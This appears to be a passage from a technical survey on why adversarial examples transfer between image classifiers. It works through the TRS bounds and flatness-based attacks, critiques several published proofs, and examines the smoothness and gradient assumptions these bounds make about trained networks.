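| 0.99 | 68% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 38% | vacuous |
| 0.5 | vacuous | vacuous |

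These values are favorable to the bound. They describe a source model that the attacker can fool only by using nine tenths of the perturbation budget in exactly the right direction, and a target model that is fooled by any perturbation with no uphill component. Some such imbalance is unavoidable, because the bound can be positive only if c_G is greater than c_F. For a model and its exact copy, c_G can't exceed c_F, since c_G is a minimum and c_F a maximum of nearly the same quantity. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about transfer between identical models, even though every successful attack transfers between them.

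### Proof of the lower bound

A targeted attack can fail to transfer in four ways. The source may mislabel the clean input, the target may mislabel it, the attack may fail on the source, or it may fail on the target. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Therefore

Pr(transfer) ≥ 1 − η_F − η_G − α − Pr(attack fails on target)

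Only the last term is unknown, and the rest of the proof limits it.

The Taylor inequality comes next. After the attack, the source's loss for t is at least ℓ_F(x, t) + δ · ∇ℓ_F(x, t) − βε²/2. If that already exceeds m_F(x), the attack has failed. Rearranging, the attack fails on the source whenever δ · u_F > c_F. But it fails with probability at most α, so

Pr(δ · u_F > c_F) ≤ α

For the target, the proof uses the other side of the inequality, which shows that the loss for t is at most ℓ_G(x, t) + δ · ∇ℓ_G(x, t) + βε²/2. The attack can therefore fail on the target only if δ · u_G > c_G, so the proof only needs to show that this rarely happens.

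At this point the proof has information about δ · u_F and needs information about δ · u_G. A short lemma connects them. The two products differ by δ · (u_G − u_F), which is at most ε times the length of u_G − u_F. Both vectors have length 1, so the squared length of their difference is 1 + 1 − 2S. Hence

δ · u_G ≤ δ · u_F + ε√(2 − 2S)

The lemma's penalty is zero when the gradients are parallel, 0.45ε at a similarity of 0.9, ε at 0.5, and 1.41ε when the gradients are perpendicular. This penalty is much larger than in the one-step theory, where a perturbation that points exactly down the source's gradient loses only ε(1 − S) on the target, or 0.1ε at a similarity of 0.9. The lemma's penalty is larger because the theorem has to allow for perturbations in any direction, including the worst one, which lies along the difference between the two gradients.

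Let T = c_F + ε√(2 − 2S_min). By the lemma, δ · u_G exceeds T with probability at most α. When it does, it is still no more than ε, because δ is no longer than that. The average therefore satisfies

E[δ · u_G] ≤ αε + (1 − α)T

Markov's inequality, applied after adding ε to both δ · u_G and c_G, turns this average back into a probability:

Pr(δ · u_G > c_G) ≤ (ε + E[δ · u_G]) / (ε + c_G) ≤ [ε(1 + α) + (1 − α)T] / (ε + c_G)

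This requires c_G to be greater than −ε. Substituting the result into the union bound and writing out T gives the theorem.

### An upper bound for small attack radii

The lower bound can show that two models share many adversarial examples, but a defender wants to know that they share few. For that, *TRS* adds an assumption that no input gradient of either model, at any input and for any label, is longer than B. Then

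Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²]

provided that the denominator is positive. Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' expected losses on clean data, S_max is the highest gradient similarity over all inputs and labels, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's label t on a clean input.

The theorem defines ℓ_min as the minimum loss for class t over all inputs, which would include genuine examples of t. A good classifier has almost no loss for t on those examples, so ℓ_min would be close to zero and the denominator negative. If the attacker does not perturb images of class t, the proof needs the minimum only over inputs from other classes. That minimum can be several units if both models classify those inputs correctly and with high confidence.

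For an example, let both expected losses be 0.05, ℓ_min = 4, B = 2 and ε = 0.5.

| Highest similarity | Upper bound, β = 0.5 | Upper bound, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (parallel) | 5.3% | 10.0% |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| −1 (opposite) | 3.5% | 5.0% |

Doubling the radius to 1 makes the bound useless. With β = 0.5 and perpendicular gradients it becomes 117%, and with parallel gradients the denominator is negative, so the theorem doesn't apply.

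The attack's success rate on the source model does not appear in the formula. *TRS* explains that, for an upper bound, it is enough to consider attacks that always succeed. In fact, the proof never uses the success rate, so the bound holds for every perturbation within the radius.

### Proof of the upper bound

Suppose that the attack transfers. On the adversarial example, each model's loss for the correct label y is then higher than its loss for t. By the Taylor inequality, the source's loss for y can have risen by at most δ · ∇ℓ_F(x, y) + βε²/2. Putting these together,

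δ · ∇ℓ_F(x, y) ≥ ℓ_F(x + δ, t) − ℓ_F(x, y) − βε²/2

and the same holds for the target. So a perturbation that transfers has to climb a long way up both gradients at once. These are now the gradients of the loss for the correct label, whereas the lower bound used the gradients for t.

The lemma that limits this climb is a matter of halving an angle. If the gradients are θ apart, the best compromise direction lies midway between them and makes an angle of θ/2 with each. Any other direction is further from at least one. Since cos(θ/2) = √((1 + cos θ)/2), at least one of the two models must satisfy

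δ · u ≤ ε√((1 + S_max)/2)

where u is now that model's unit gradient for y. If the gradients are perpendicular, a perturbation can achieve at most 71% of the full climb on both models. If they are opposite, moving up one means moving down the other.

Take a model for which the climb is limited in this way, and suppose that it is the source. Its gradient is no longer than B, so δ · ∇ℓ_F(x, y) is at most εB√((1 + S_max)/2). The loss for t can't have dropped far either, because

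ℓ_F(x + δ, t) ≥ ℓ_F(x, t) − εB − βε²/2

Combining the three inequalities gives

ℓ_F(x, y) ≥ ℓ_F(x, t) − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²

The right-hand side is at least D, the denominator in the theorem. So whenever an attack transfers, at least one of the two models has a loss of at least D on the clean input. Markov's inequality bounds the probability of this by ξ_F/D for the source and ξ_G/D for the target, and adding the two bounds completes the proof.

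The argument essentially shows that only inputs on which a model was already doing badly can transfer, and that accurate models have few such inputs. How badly the model must have been doing depends on the angle between the gradients.

### Untargeted attacks

When any wrong answer will do, the attacker raises the loss for the correct label y instead of lowering the loss for t. The signs in the lower bound change accordingly:

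Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) − c_F(1 − α)] / (ε − c_G) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c_G)] √(2 − 2S_min)

The thresholds now concern the climb up the gradient of the loss for y. With m as the smallest loss for any wrong label on the adversarial example,

c_F = the minimum over clean inputs of [m_F(x) − ℓ_F(x, y) − βε²/2] / ‖∇ℓ_F(x, y)‖

c_G = the maximum over clean inputs of [m_G(x) − ℓ_G(x, y) + βε²/2] / ‖∇ℓ_G(x, y)‖

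A climb of less than c_F can't fool the source, and a climb of c_G or more always fools the target. The proof follows the same four steps, but this time it applies Markov's inequality to ε − δ · u_G, which is never negative. This step requires c_G to be less than ε. For the bound to be positive, c_G must now be smaller than c_F, so again the target must be easier to fool than the source.

These thresholds range only over inputs that can occur in the data, each with its correct label, whereas the targeted thresholds range over every possible input. This restriction is an improvement because a network may behave strangely on pixel arrays that no camera would produce. However, *TRS* still defines β and both extremes of gradient similarity over the entire input space.

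The untargeted upper bound has the same formula as the targeted one. The two models may output different wrong labels, so the proof replaces t with whichever label each model outputs, and ℓ_min becomes the smallest loss that either model gives to any wrong label on a clean input. With ten classes, each input has nine wrong labels to consider instead of one, so ℓ_min can only get smaller, which weakens the bound. ℓ_min drops to about 0.7 if even one photograph gets a probability of about one half each for cat and dog from one of the models.

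### A result that uses no gradients

An appendix to *TRS* takes a different approach, limiting how much the attack changes the overall distribution of inputs. It doesn't use gradients, smoothness or a limit on the size of δ. The change is measured by the total variation distance ρ, which is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between the probability that a clean input falls in the set and the probability that an attacked input does. When ρ is small, someone who sees only the stream of inputs would have trouble telling whether an attack was under way.

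Suppose that both models have an error rate of at most e on clean data. They can disagree about a clean input only if at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree with probability at most 2e. The inputs on which they disagree form a set, and the attack can increase the probability of landing in any set by at most ρ. The two models therefore disagree about an attacked input with probability at most 2e + ρ. If the attack fools the source with probability at least 1 − α, then

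Pr(attack fools target) ≥ 1 − α − 2e − ρ

For example, with α = 0.05, e = 0.02 and ρ = 0.1, the attack fools the target at least 81% of the time. The theorem is stated for two classes, but the argument works for any number of classes, because a target that predicts the same wrong label as the source is also wrong.

*TRS* takes this as a reason to expect transfer in practice, since defenders want accurate models and accurate models agree with each other. But ordinary adversarial examples do not have a small ρ. If each altered image keeps its original correct label, the source gets at most 2% of clean inputs wrong but at least 95% of attacked inputs, so ρ is at least 0.93. The guarantee is then at most 0.95 − 0.04 − 0.93, or −2%. In general, the same calculation gives a guarantee of at most −e.

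So the theorem is informative only when the attack changes the correct answer for many of the inputs, or when the input doesn't determine the correct answer. For example, an attack that turned pictures of dogs into convincing pictures of cats would meet the first condition, and two accurate models would both answer "cat". But the theorem can't explain why a faint pattern of noise fools two models at once.

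### How smoothness makes gradient similarity matter more

*TRS* simplifies the lower bound to C − k√(1 − S_min) to interpret it, where C and k are positive constants. Similarity is the only quantity that involves both models, so for a given pair of accurate models and an effective attack, more similar gradients mean a higher guaranteed rate of transfer. Reducing β raises C and lowers k, because it moves c_F and c_G in the attacker's favour. It also increases the denominator of the upper bound, which makes that bound smaller.

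A smaller β therefore moves the two bounds closer together, so the transfer probability has to follow gradient similarity more closely. This is why *TRS* advises defenders to reduce both β and gradient similarity. As the zigzags show, dissimilar gradients can fail to prevent transfer when the models aren't smooth. Smoothing models with nearly parallel gradients may be worse for the defender than not smoothing them at all, since in the earlier example the lower β raised the guaranteed transfer rate from 37% to 68% at a similarity of 0.99.

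The directions of these effects follow from the formulas, but two steps in the interpretation do not follow from the theorems alone. One is that C is positive. *TRS* argues that c_G is small because β is small and gradients are large. If c_G is zero, C is positive only when c_F is below −ε(2α + η_F + η_G)/(1 − α). This is a further assumption about how hard the source is to fool, and trained networks may not satisfy it.

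The other concerns how much the upper bound owes to dissimilarity. Going from parallel to perpendicular gradients reduces the multiplier of εB from 2 to 1.71, which has the same effect as shortening all the gradients by 15%. A much cruder argument often does better. If no gradient is longer than B, an attack can raise the source's loss for y by at most εB and lower its loss for t by at most εB. It can therefore fool the source only where the clean loss was at least ℓ_min − 2εB, and Markov's inequality gives

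Pr(transfer) ≤ Pr(attack fools source) ≤ ξ_F / (ℓ_min − 2εB)

This bound does not depend on the target, the angle between the gradients, or β. In the example with ε = 0.5, it gives 2.5%, which is lower than every value in the upper-bound table, including those for opposite gradients. The theorem's bound is up to twice as large because it adds the two models' expected losses.

Dissimilar gradients do help at larger radii, where the crude bound is nearly or already vacuous. With perpendicular gradients and β = 0, the theorem gives the better nonvacuous bound for radii between about 0.87 and 1.14. With β = 0.5, that range shrinks to between about 0.98 and 1.00. This gives some support to the paper's reading, since dissimilar gradients help the defender more when the models are smoother. But for many radii, the guarantee comes from short gradients and low clean loss, and the angle contributes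 nothing.

*TRS* recommends keeping B small, in line with the formula, but its training method aims for perpendicular gradients rather than opposite ones. Opposite gradients would minimize the upper bound, but the two models would then contradict each other.

Later researchers have adapted both theorems to argue separately about attackers' source models and defenders' target models. They had to modify the bounds because *TRS* uses the same β and B for both models. Zhang and colleagues replaced β in the untargeted lower bound with each model's largest local curvature. Zimmer and Karame gave each model its own smoothness and maximum gradient size in the untargeted upper bound, then made a similar substitution.

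## The view that flatness around the adversarial example matters, and its critics

Many perturbations within the attack radius fool the source model, so an attacker can choose among them without changing the model. Since 2022, several groups have argued for choosing an example around which the source's loss stays high, a property they call flatness. Flatness concerns the loss near the adversarial example x′ = x + δ, whereas the one-step theory uses gradients at the clean input x and a smoothness constant β that must hold everywhere.

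### Flatness and smoothness

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two measures of flatness over the points within a distance r of the adversarial example x′. Zeroth-order flatness, Z, is the largest drop in the source model's loss from x′ to any of those points. First-order flatness, W, is r times the largest gradient norm among them. Small values mean a flat neighbourhood. Z cannot exceed W, because the loss can drop over a distance r by at most r times the steepest slope.

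The ramp and the ripple from the start show how flatness differs from smoothness. The ramp ℓ(x) = 10x has β = 0 but is flat nowhere, since moving back by 0.05 always lowers the loss by 0.5. The ripple has β = 10, yet its loss never drops by more than 0.002. The Taylor inequality connects the two properties:

Z ≤ r‖∇ℓ_F(x′)‖ + βr²/2

A smooth source model is flat around any example where its gradient is small. Attackers can pursue smoothness separately, for instance through sharpness-aware training of the source (which favours weights that can change slightly without raising the training loss much), and *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2024) treats smoothness and flatness as distinct contributors to transfer. A large target gradient at the clean input helps the attacker, but on this view the source's gradient at the finished adversarial example should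 be small.

### Why a sharp peak might belong to one model only

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, argued that an adversarial example at a sharp optimum is sensitive to changes in the source model's parameters, so a slightly different model may classify it correctly.

The argument is exact if the target's loss surface is a shifted copy of the source's, so that ℓ_G(z) = ℓ_F(z + s) for some shift s no longer than r. The target's loss at x′ is then the source's loss at x′ + s, which is at least ℓ_F(x′) − Z. For example, the source's loss might have one peak that is 5 high and falls by 50 per unit of distance, and another that is 4 high and falls by 4 per unit. A white-box attacker would pick the first because it is higher. If the target's surface is shifted by 0.1, an example at the top of the first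 peak has a loss of 0 on the target, and one at the top of the second has a loss of 3.6.

But trained networks differ by more than a shift. If the target has no peak near x′, a broad peak on the source doesn't help, so the case for flatness rests mainly on experiments. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) explicitly assumed that, of two adversarial examples for the same image, the one with smaller gradients around it is more likely to transfer. They tested this by adding a penalty on nearby gradients to two standard attacks. Average success against seven other models rose by 5.3% for one attack and 7.2% for the other.

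An attack can't rely on a gradient penalty alone, because the flattest point within the attack radius may well be the clean image. When the source model classifies that image correctly and with great confidence, the loss around it is close to zero and so is the gradient. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) therefore look for regions where the average loss is high and its standard deviation is low. A later paper, *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), accepts that flatness helps but warns that it is difficult to keep the loss high at the same time.

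### Fan and colleagues' bound

Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory* (2024), challenged the belief that flatter examples necessarily transfer better. They start from the gap between the two models' losses, d(x) = ℓ_G(x) − ℓ_F(x), and try to bound its average square on adversarial examples using information about the source and about clean inputs. For small perturbations, their theorem is

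E[d(x′)²] ≤ E[d(x)² + C‖δ‖²‖∇d(x)‖²] + (1 + C) E[‖δ‖²‖∇ℓ_F(x′)‖²] + 2 E[‖δ‖² Σᵢ |∂²ℓ_F(x′)/∂xᵢ²|]

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| E[d(x)² + C‖δ‖²‖∇d(x)‖²] | Model difference: how far the losses and gradients of the two models differ on clean inputs |
| (1 + C) E[‖δ‖²‖∇ℓ_F(x′)‖²] | First-order term: how steep the source's loss is at the adversarial example |
| 2 E[‖δ‖² Σᵢ \|∂²ℓ_F(x′)/∂xᵢ²\|] | Second-order term: how sharply the source's loss bends there along each pixel value |

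The constant C lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how quickly the probability of natural images changes from one image to the next. Among other things, the theorem assumes that the example's loss is at least as high on the source as on the target, and that the source is a network built from linear layers and ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero.

For a perturbation of given length, the attacker's choice of direction affects only the last two terms. Fan and colleagues identify flatness with the first-order term and argue that minimizing it may leave the second-order term large. They illustrate this with f(x) = sin(x²). At x = 0 the slope is zero but the second derivative is 2. At about x = 0.81 the second derivative is zero and the slope is 1.28, so the sum of the slope and second derivative is smaller there, although the function is steeper.

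The proof doesn't support this argument. The curvature term first appears with a minus sign, so more curvature would lower the bound, but the last step replaces the term with a positive absolute value. This is a valid way to loosen an upper bound, but one could just as well drop the term, leaving only model difference and the first-order term. To justify the sign, the paper also assumes that the second derivative of the source's confidence in the correct label is zero. The second derivative of the loss along each pixel value would then equal the square of the first derivative, so the second-order term would be a multiple of the first-order term, not a separate quantity.

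Other steps are wrong. The proof twice drops the cross term from a square, in effect using (a + b)² ≤ a² + b², which fails whenever a and b have the same sign. It also trades the target's gradient at x′ for gradients at clean inputs through a change of variables that is valid only if the attacker adds the same δ to every image. Finally, with K for the whole right-hand side of the theorem, the paper concludes that

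ℓ_G(x′)² ≥ |ℓ_F(x′)² − K|

If the source's loss is 2 and the target's is 1, the squared gap is 1, and with K = 1 the inequality would require 1 ≥ 3. The correct step subtracts √K from the source's root-mean-square loss, which gives 2 − 1 = 1.

Their conclusion that flatness doesn't guarantee transfer is still right, but for a simpler reason. Flatness is a property of the source model's loss, and the target model can have a low loss at x′ however flat the source's loss is there.

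### The experiment behind the critique

Fan and colleagues then built an attack, TPA, and tested it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. The table gives success rates for examples made on ResNet-50. RAP is Qin and colleagues' flatness method, MI is an older attack that smooths its steps with momentum, and BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image without aiming for flatness. ViT and Swin are transformers, an architecture quite unlike ResNet-50.

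| Attack | Average over 13 other models | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 73% | 43% | 56% |
| RAP | 89% | 63% | 61% |
| BSR | 92% | 82% | 77% |
| TPA | 98% | 94% | 91% |

Targeted attacks were much harder. TPA made DenseNet-121 output the chosen label for 32% of images, compared with 19% for RAP. On Swin, the rates were 10% for TPA and 6% for RAP.

These are strong results for TPA but weak evidence against flatness, because TPA also seeks flat regions. It rewards a high loss on the source and penalises the average gradient size around the example. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, group it with Ge and colleagues' method. Fan and colleagues say TPA differs from earlier methods because those penalise the gradient only at x′, but Ge and colleagues' method also samples gradients at nearby points. The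 experiment did not include that method as a baseline, so it can't show whether TPA improves on the method most similar to it.

Fan and colleagues also argue that shrinking the nearby gradients shrinks the second derivatives, but the ripple is a counterexample.

Two of their results do bear on the dispute. BSR beat RAP by almost 20 percentage points on ViT without seeking flatness, so other properties of an example can matter more than flatness. And when the researchers increased the weight of TPA's gradient penalty, success rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to the attack putting too little weight on the loss. A more direct test would compare examples with equal loss on the source model but different flatness.

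### Deceptive flatness

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, published in November 2025, argues by contrast that flatness helps but that existing attacks measure it badly. An attack that searches for small gradients may end in a narrow flat area with steep sides, which the paper calls deceptive flatness. To avoid this, the paper combines two measures, Z and W, into A = bZ + (1 − b)W, with b between 0 and 1.

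With the losses written so that higher is better for the attacker, the paper's inequality is

E[ℓ_G(z)] ≥ ℓ_F(x′) − A − M

where z is a random point within r of x′. M is a model-discrepancy term, which must be at least as large as the biggest gap between the two models' losses in that neighbourhood. The paper adapts it from a theorem in *NICO++* (2022), a benchmark for domain generalisation, where a model has to work on kinds of images that were absent from its training data. In the adaptation, the source and target models stand in for the familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images.

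The proof has two steps. Throughout the neighbourhood, the source's loss is at most Z below its value at x′. Since Z is at most W, the loss is also at most A below that value. By the definition of M, the target's loss is at most M below the source's. Subtracting A and M from the source's loss at x′ gives the result.

Suppose the source's loss at x′ is 5, Z = 0.5, W = 1 and M = 2. With equal weights, A is 0.75 and the target's average loss near x′ is at least 2.25. Using Z alone raises this bound to 2.5. Adding first-order information can never improve the bound, because W is never smaller than Z. For the same reason, W already reflects any steep side within the radius, so deceptive flatness must come from too small a radius or too few sampled points.

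More seriously, the flatness term is there only because the inequality averages over neighbours of x′. The attacker submits x′ itself, and at that point the definition of M directly gives

ℓ_G(x′) ≥ ℓ_F(x′) − M

In the example, this guarantees a loss of 3 whatever Z and W are. The paper's appendix includes this simpler inequality as a step towards the full one.

The bound is also supposed to show whether the attack transfers, but that depends on the size of M. If the target classifies x′ correctly with a loss of 0.1, M has to be at least 4.9, and the guarantee falls to 0.1 or less. The bound holds whether or not the attack transfers, because M has to be large enough to account for any failure.

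In tests on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, the attack fooled other models more often than three competing methods did. Its examples, made on the convolutional network Inception-v3, fooled six other convolutional networks 92% of the time on average, compared with 87% for the method of Ge and colleagues and 79% for those of Qin and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues. On a vision transformer, the attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 51% for Ge's method, 24% for Qin's and 39% for Qiu's.

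It is less clear that the combined flatness measure itself helps. Adding it to a basic attack that already sampled nearby points raised average success from 58.5% to 67.5% across six varied targets. But the upgraded attack also raised the loss at three further points near each sample, and it took almost four times as long. The explicit flatness terms had only about 0.3% of the weight given to the loss at each point. Raising the loss at several nearby points does favour broad peaks, so the result is compatible with the flatness view, but it doesn't show that mixing Z and W caused the improvement.

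### What an attacker can compute without the target

All of these bounds require information about the target, but they differ in which information and where an observer would have to measure it.

| Bound | Computable from the source alone | Requires the target |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient formula | Direction of the step | Target's gradient size and smoothness, and the cosine at the clean input |
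| *TRS* lower bound | Source's error rate and the attack's failure rate on it | Target's error rate and success threshold, and the lowest cosine |
| Fan and colleagues | First and second derivatives at x′ | Differences in loss and gradient at clean inputs |
| *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* | Loss and flatness at x′ | Largest gap in loss near x′ |
| Zheng and colleagues | Worst source loss near x′ and the number of source models | Largest gap in average loss over all examples that fool the sources |

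Flatness appeals to attackers partly because they can compute it without any access to the target. Computing the cosine requires the target's gradient but not an attack, so one can use it to predict the outcome of an attack and then test the prediction. Calculating M requires the target's loss near the adversarial example, and anyone who has that usually knows already whether the attack worked.

Zheng and colleagues have a better theoretical reason to include flatness. They treat the attacker's source models as a random sample from a larger population of models, and the targets as coming from another. Flatness helps to bound the error from having only a few source models, much as it does in some theories of how trained networks generalise to new data. Extending the bound from the source population to the targets still requires a discrepancy term. In its simplest version, this term is the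 largest difference in average loss between the two populations, so it restates how far they differ, as M does for two models. Zheng and colleagues call the terms that depend on the target intractable. Although they advocate flatness, they agree with Fan and colleagues that sharpness by itself can't guarantee high transferability.

The model-difference term in Fan and colleagues' theorem is closer to the cosine, because it uses clean inputs. In fact, it contains the cosine:

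‖∇d‖² = ‖∇ℓ_G‖² + ‖∇ℓ_F‖² − 2S‖∇ℓ_G‖‖∇ℓ_F‖

For the two-pixel gradients (3, 4) and (2, 0), the squared length of ∇d is 25 + 4 − 12 = 17. Fan and colleagues expect the term to be small when both models have low losses on clean images, and infer that a source model only needs to make predictions similar to the target's. However, similar predictions don't imply similar gradients. Accurate image classifiers often have nearly perpendicular gradients, which makes the squared length of ∇d about equal to the sum of the two gradients' squared lengths.

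## What the bounds assume about trained networks

The theorems in *TRS* apply to any two models that meet their conditions, but ordinary image classifiers violate several of those conditions. Some violations are easy to repair, usually by allowing a small share of inputs to break the condition and adjusting the bound for that share. Others reflect how trained networks behave on most images.

### Gradients that jump

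Most convolutional image classifiers use ReLUs, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 as their input passes zero. These classifiers therefore have no finite β, like the model with zigzag boundaries. *TRS* built its ensembles from ResNet-20, which normally uses ReLUs, so the theorems don't strictly apply to the networks in the paper's experiments.

The gradient is undefined at the kink itself. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes the usual substitute, the Clarke subdifferential, which contains the limits of nearby gradients and everything between them. For a ReLU at zero, it contains every slope from 0 to 1. Gradient size is then defined at every input, but the gradient still jumps at the kink, so β is still infinite.

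Smooth activation functions make β finite. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) discusses one of them, softplus, ln(1 + e^(kz))/k, which rounds off the ReLU's corner. Its second derivative is at most k/4. With k = 100, softplus differs from a ReLU by less than 0.007 everywhere, but its second derivative reaches 25. A network can therefore behave almost exactly like a ReLU network and have a finite but very large β.

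For networks that keep their ReLUs, the bounds can use τ instead of β, where τ is the largest change in the gradient between a clean input and any point within the attack radius. Integrating along the step, as in the proof of the Taylor inequality, gives a margin of τε, which replaces βε²/2 throughout the theorems. Kinks far from the data no longer affect the bounds, because τ depends only on gradients within the attack radius of clean inputs.

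This version is useful only if the gradient changes little within the radius, and Jiang and Chen's measurements suggest that it often changes a lot. They found an average cosine of 0.64 for ResNet-50 under slight noise. If the gradient's length stays constant, it changes by 85% of that length at this cosine, so the margin is almost as large as the predicted change in loss. Their three attack-resistant models had cosines of at least 0.98, which correspond to a change of at most 20%.

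### What sampled curvature leaves out

Zhang and colleagues replace β with σ, the largest local curvature over the data distribution. Their source models include ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which are ReLU networks, and σ does not account for the kinks in such networks. Between kinks, the network's scores are linear in the input, so the only curvature in the loss comes from cross-entropy.

Suppose the loss is ℓ(x) = x + 50 max(0, x − 0.1) and every clean input lies below 0.1. The second derivative is zero at every clean input. A linear estimate from 0 therefore gives a loss increase of 0.2 for a step to 0.2, but the actual increase is 5.2.

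For smooth networks, the Taylor inequality needs a limit on curvature along the whole path from x to x + δ, but σ measures curvature only at the clean input x. Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial training uses many examples that lie outside the set of natural images. Their bound therefore needs the further assumption that the loss curves no more sharply along the attacker's path than at clean images.

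Sampling also weakens the guarantee, because the largest value in a sample is only a lower bound on the largest value overall. If 3,000 randomly drawn images all have curvature below some threshold, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of images exceed it, but the sample doesn't bound how far they exceed it. Sampling can therefore support only theorems that allow for exceptions.

### Global and local estimates

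Researchers have measured gradient size more extensively than β. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares two estimates of how fast a network's output can change. The lower estimate is the largest rate of change at any sampled image. The upper estimate is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the upper estimate was about 10²⁷ even before training, and the gap between the two estimates reached about 40 orders of magnitude.

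The product is so large because it assumes every layer receives the input it stretches most. Small errors in the layers' Lipschitz constants also multiply. Luo and colleagues found that earlier work had given the sigmoid activation a Lipschitz constant of 1, when the correct value is 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, this error would inflate the product by a factor of about a million.

The sampled estimate is probably much closer to the truth than the product. In a two-dimensional example, Khromov and Singh obtained 136 from the training points and 389 from the product, while a dense search of one million points found a maximum of 144. For ResNet-18, they mixed the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest rates of change, and the mixtures' rates were less than twice as high. Neither test rules out a steeper point elsewhere. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method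 is efficient for large networks.

The theorem requires gradients to be shorter than B at every input, but its proof uses gradient lengths only at clean inputs. Measuring gradients on clean images is therefore the right way to estimate B, with an allowance for unsampled images whose gradients are longer. With cross-entropy, the length of the loss gradient is at most √2 times the maximum rate at which the network's scores change with its input.

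Tighter provable bounds also exist. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) obtained a bound very close to the sampled value for an 18-layer fully connected residual network, but its most accurate method ran out of memory on two convolutional networks. Other methods consider only a neighbourhood of one input. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) obtained bounds well below the layer product for small perturbations, including for AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, though the advantage shrank as the radius grew. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) finds the values each layer can reach from a given region and uses them to bound the slopes of the next layer's activations. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-complete even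 locally.

Bounding β is harder because a network's curvature depends on both the slopes and the curvatures of its layers. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, add one layer at a time. If g is the network so far and f is the next layer, then

β_new ≤ β_g L_f + β_f L_g²

where L is a Lipschitz constant and β limits how fast a function's derivative can change. The squared term makes the bound grow quickly with depth. The following table applies the formula to layers that each have β = 1.

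| Layers | Bound if each layer has L = 2 | Bound if each layer has L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 28 | 3 |
| 6 | 2,016 | 6 |

Entesari and colleagues therefore recommend layers with L = 1, or a penalty on the curvature bound during training. They tested the penalty on CIFAR-10, using the bound to certify predictions, or prove that no perturbation within a given Euclidean radius can change them.

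| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 0.14 | Certified at radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, standard | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional, curvature penalty | 61% | 50% | 17% |
| Fully connected, standard | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully connected, curvature penalty | 62% | 52% | 29% |

Training a network to have a small β can thus make β small enough to be useful, though the convolutional network lost 19 points of accuracy. For another fully connected network, the curvature bounds placed accuracy under the strongest attack of radius 0.14 between 47.2% and 49.7%. These networks are small, and the radii are well below the 1.1 needed to cover a CIFAR-10 attack that changes each pixel value by up to 0.02.

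Training for robustness doesn't necessarily produce a small global β. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training steadily reduced average curvature at clean images, but in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), adversarially trained sigmoid networks still had high bounds on their global curvature. The two studies used different networks, but both results could hold for the same one, since training can reduce the loss's curvature near the data and leave it high elsewhere.

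### One input can fix the similarity

Both similarity terms in *TRS* are extremes over all inputs and labels, and the cosine is undefined wherever either gradient is zero. Excluding those points doesn't solve the problem, because the cosine can take any value near them.

Suppose that, near some input, the source's loss is x₁² + x₂² and the target's is 1 + x₁. The target's gradient points right everywhere, while the source's points away from the origin, so the cosine between them is 1 just to the right of the origin and −1 just to the left. The same happens around any ordinary minimum or maximum of one model's loss where the other model's gradient isn't zero, because the first model's gradient points in every direction within a tiny neighbourhood of that point. In these cases, S_min = −1 and S_max = 1.

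A single such point anywhere in the input space, even an image of pure static, is enough. The targeted lower bound can then be positive only if c_G is greater than ε, which would mean the attack fools the target whatever its direction. The upper bound becomes the one for parallel gradients. Neither bound reflects how the two models' gradients compare on real images.

The repair is to choose a cutoff S₀ and let κ be the share of clean images on the wrong side of it, using only the label that matters in the proof. The upper bound then uses S₀ in place of S_max and adds κ to the result. The lower bound uses S₀ in place of S_min and replaces α with α + κ in the two terms that come from Markov's inequality. With the invented numbers used earlier for the lower bound, a κ of 1% lowers the bound by just under two percentage points. Researchers can estimate κ from a sample, but the average cosine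 they usually report can't replace S_min in the proof.

### Confident predictions and the thresholds

c_F and c_G are extreme values of a ratio whose denominator is the gradient's length, so one image with a very short gradient can determine the threshold. For the untargeted theorem, such images are common because cross-entropy has a short gradient wherever the model is confident in the correct label.

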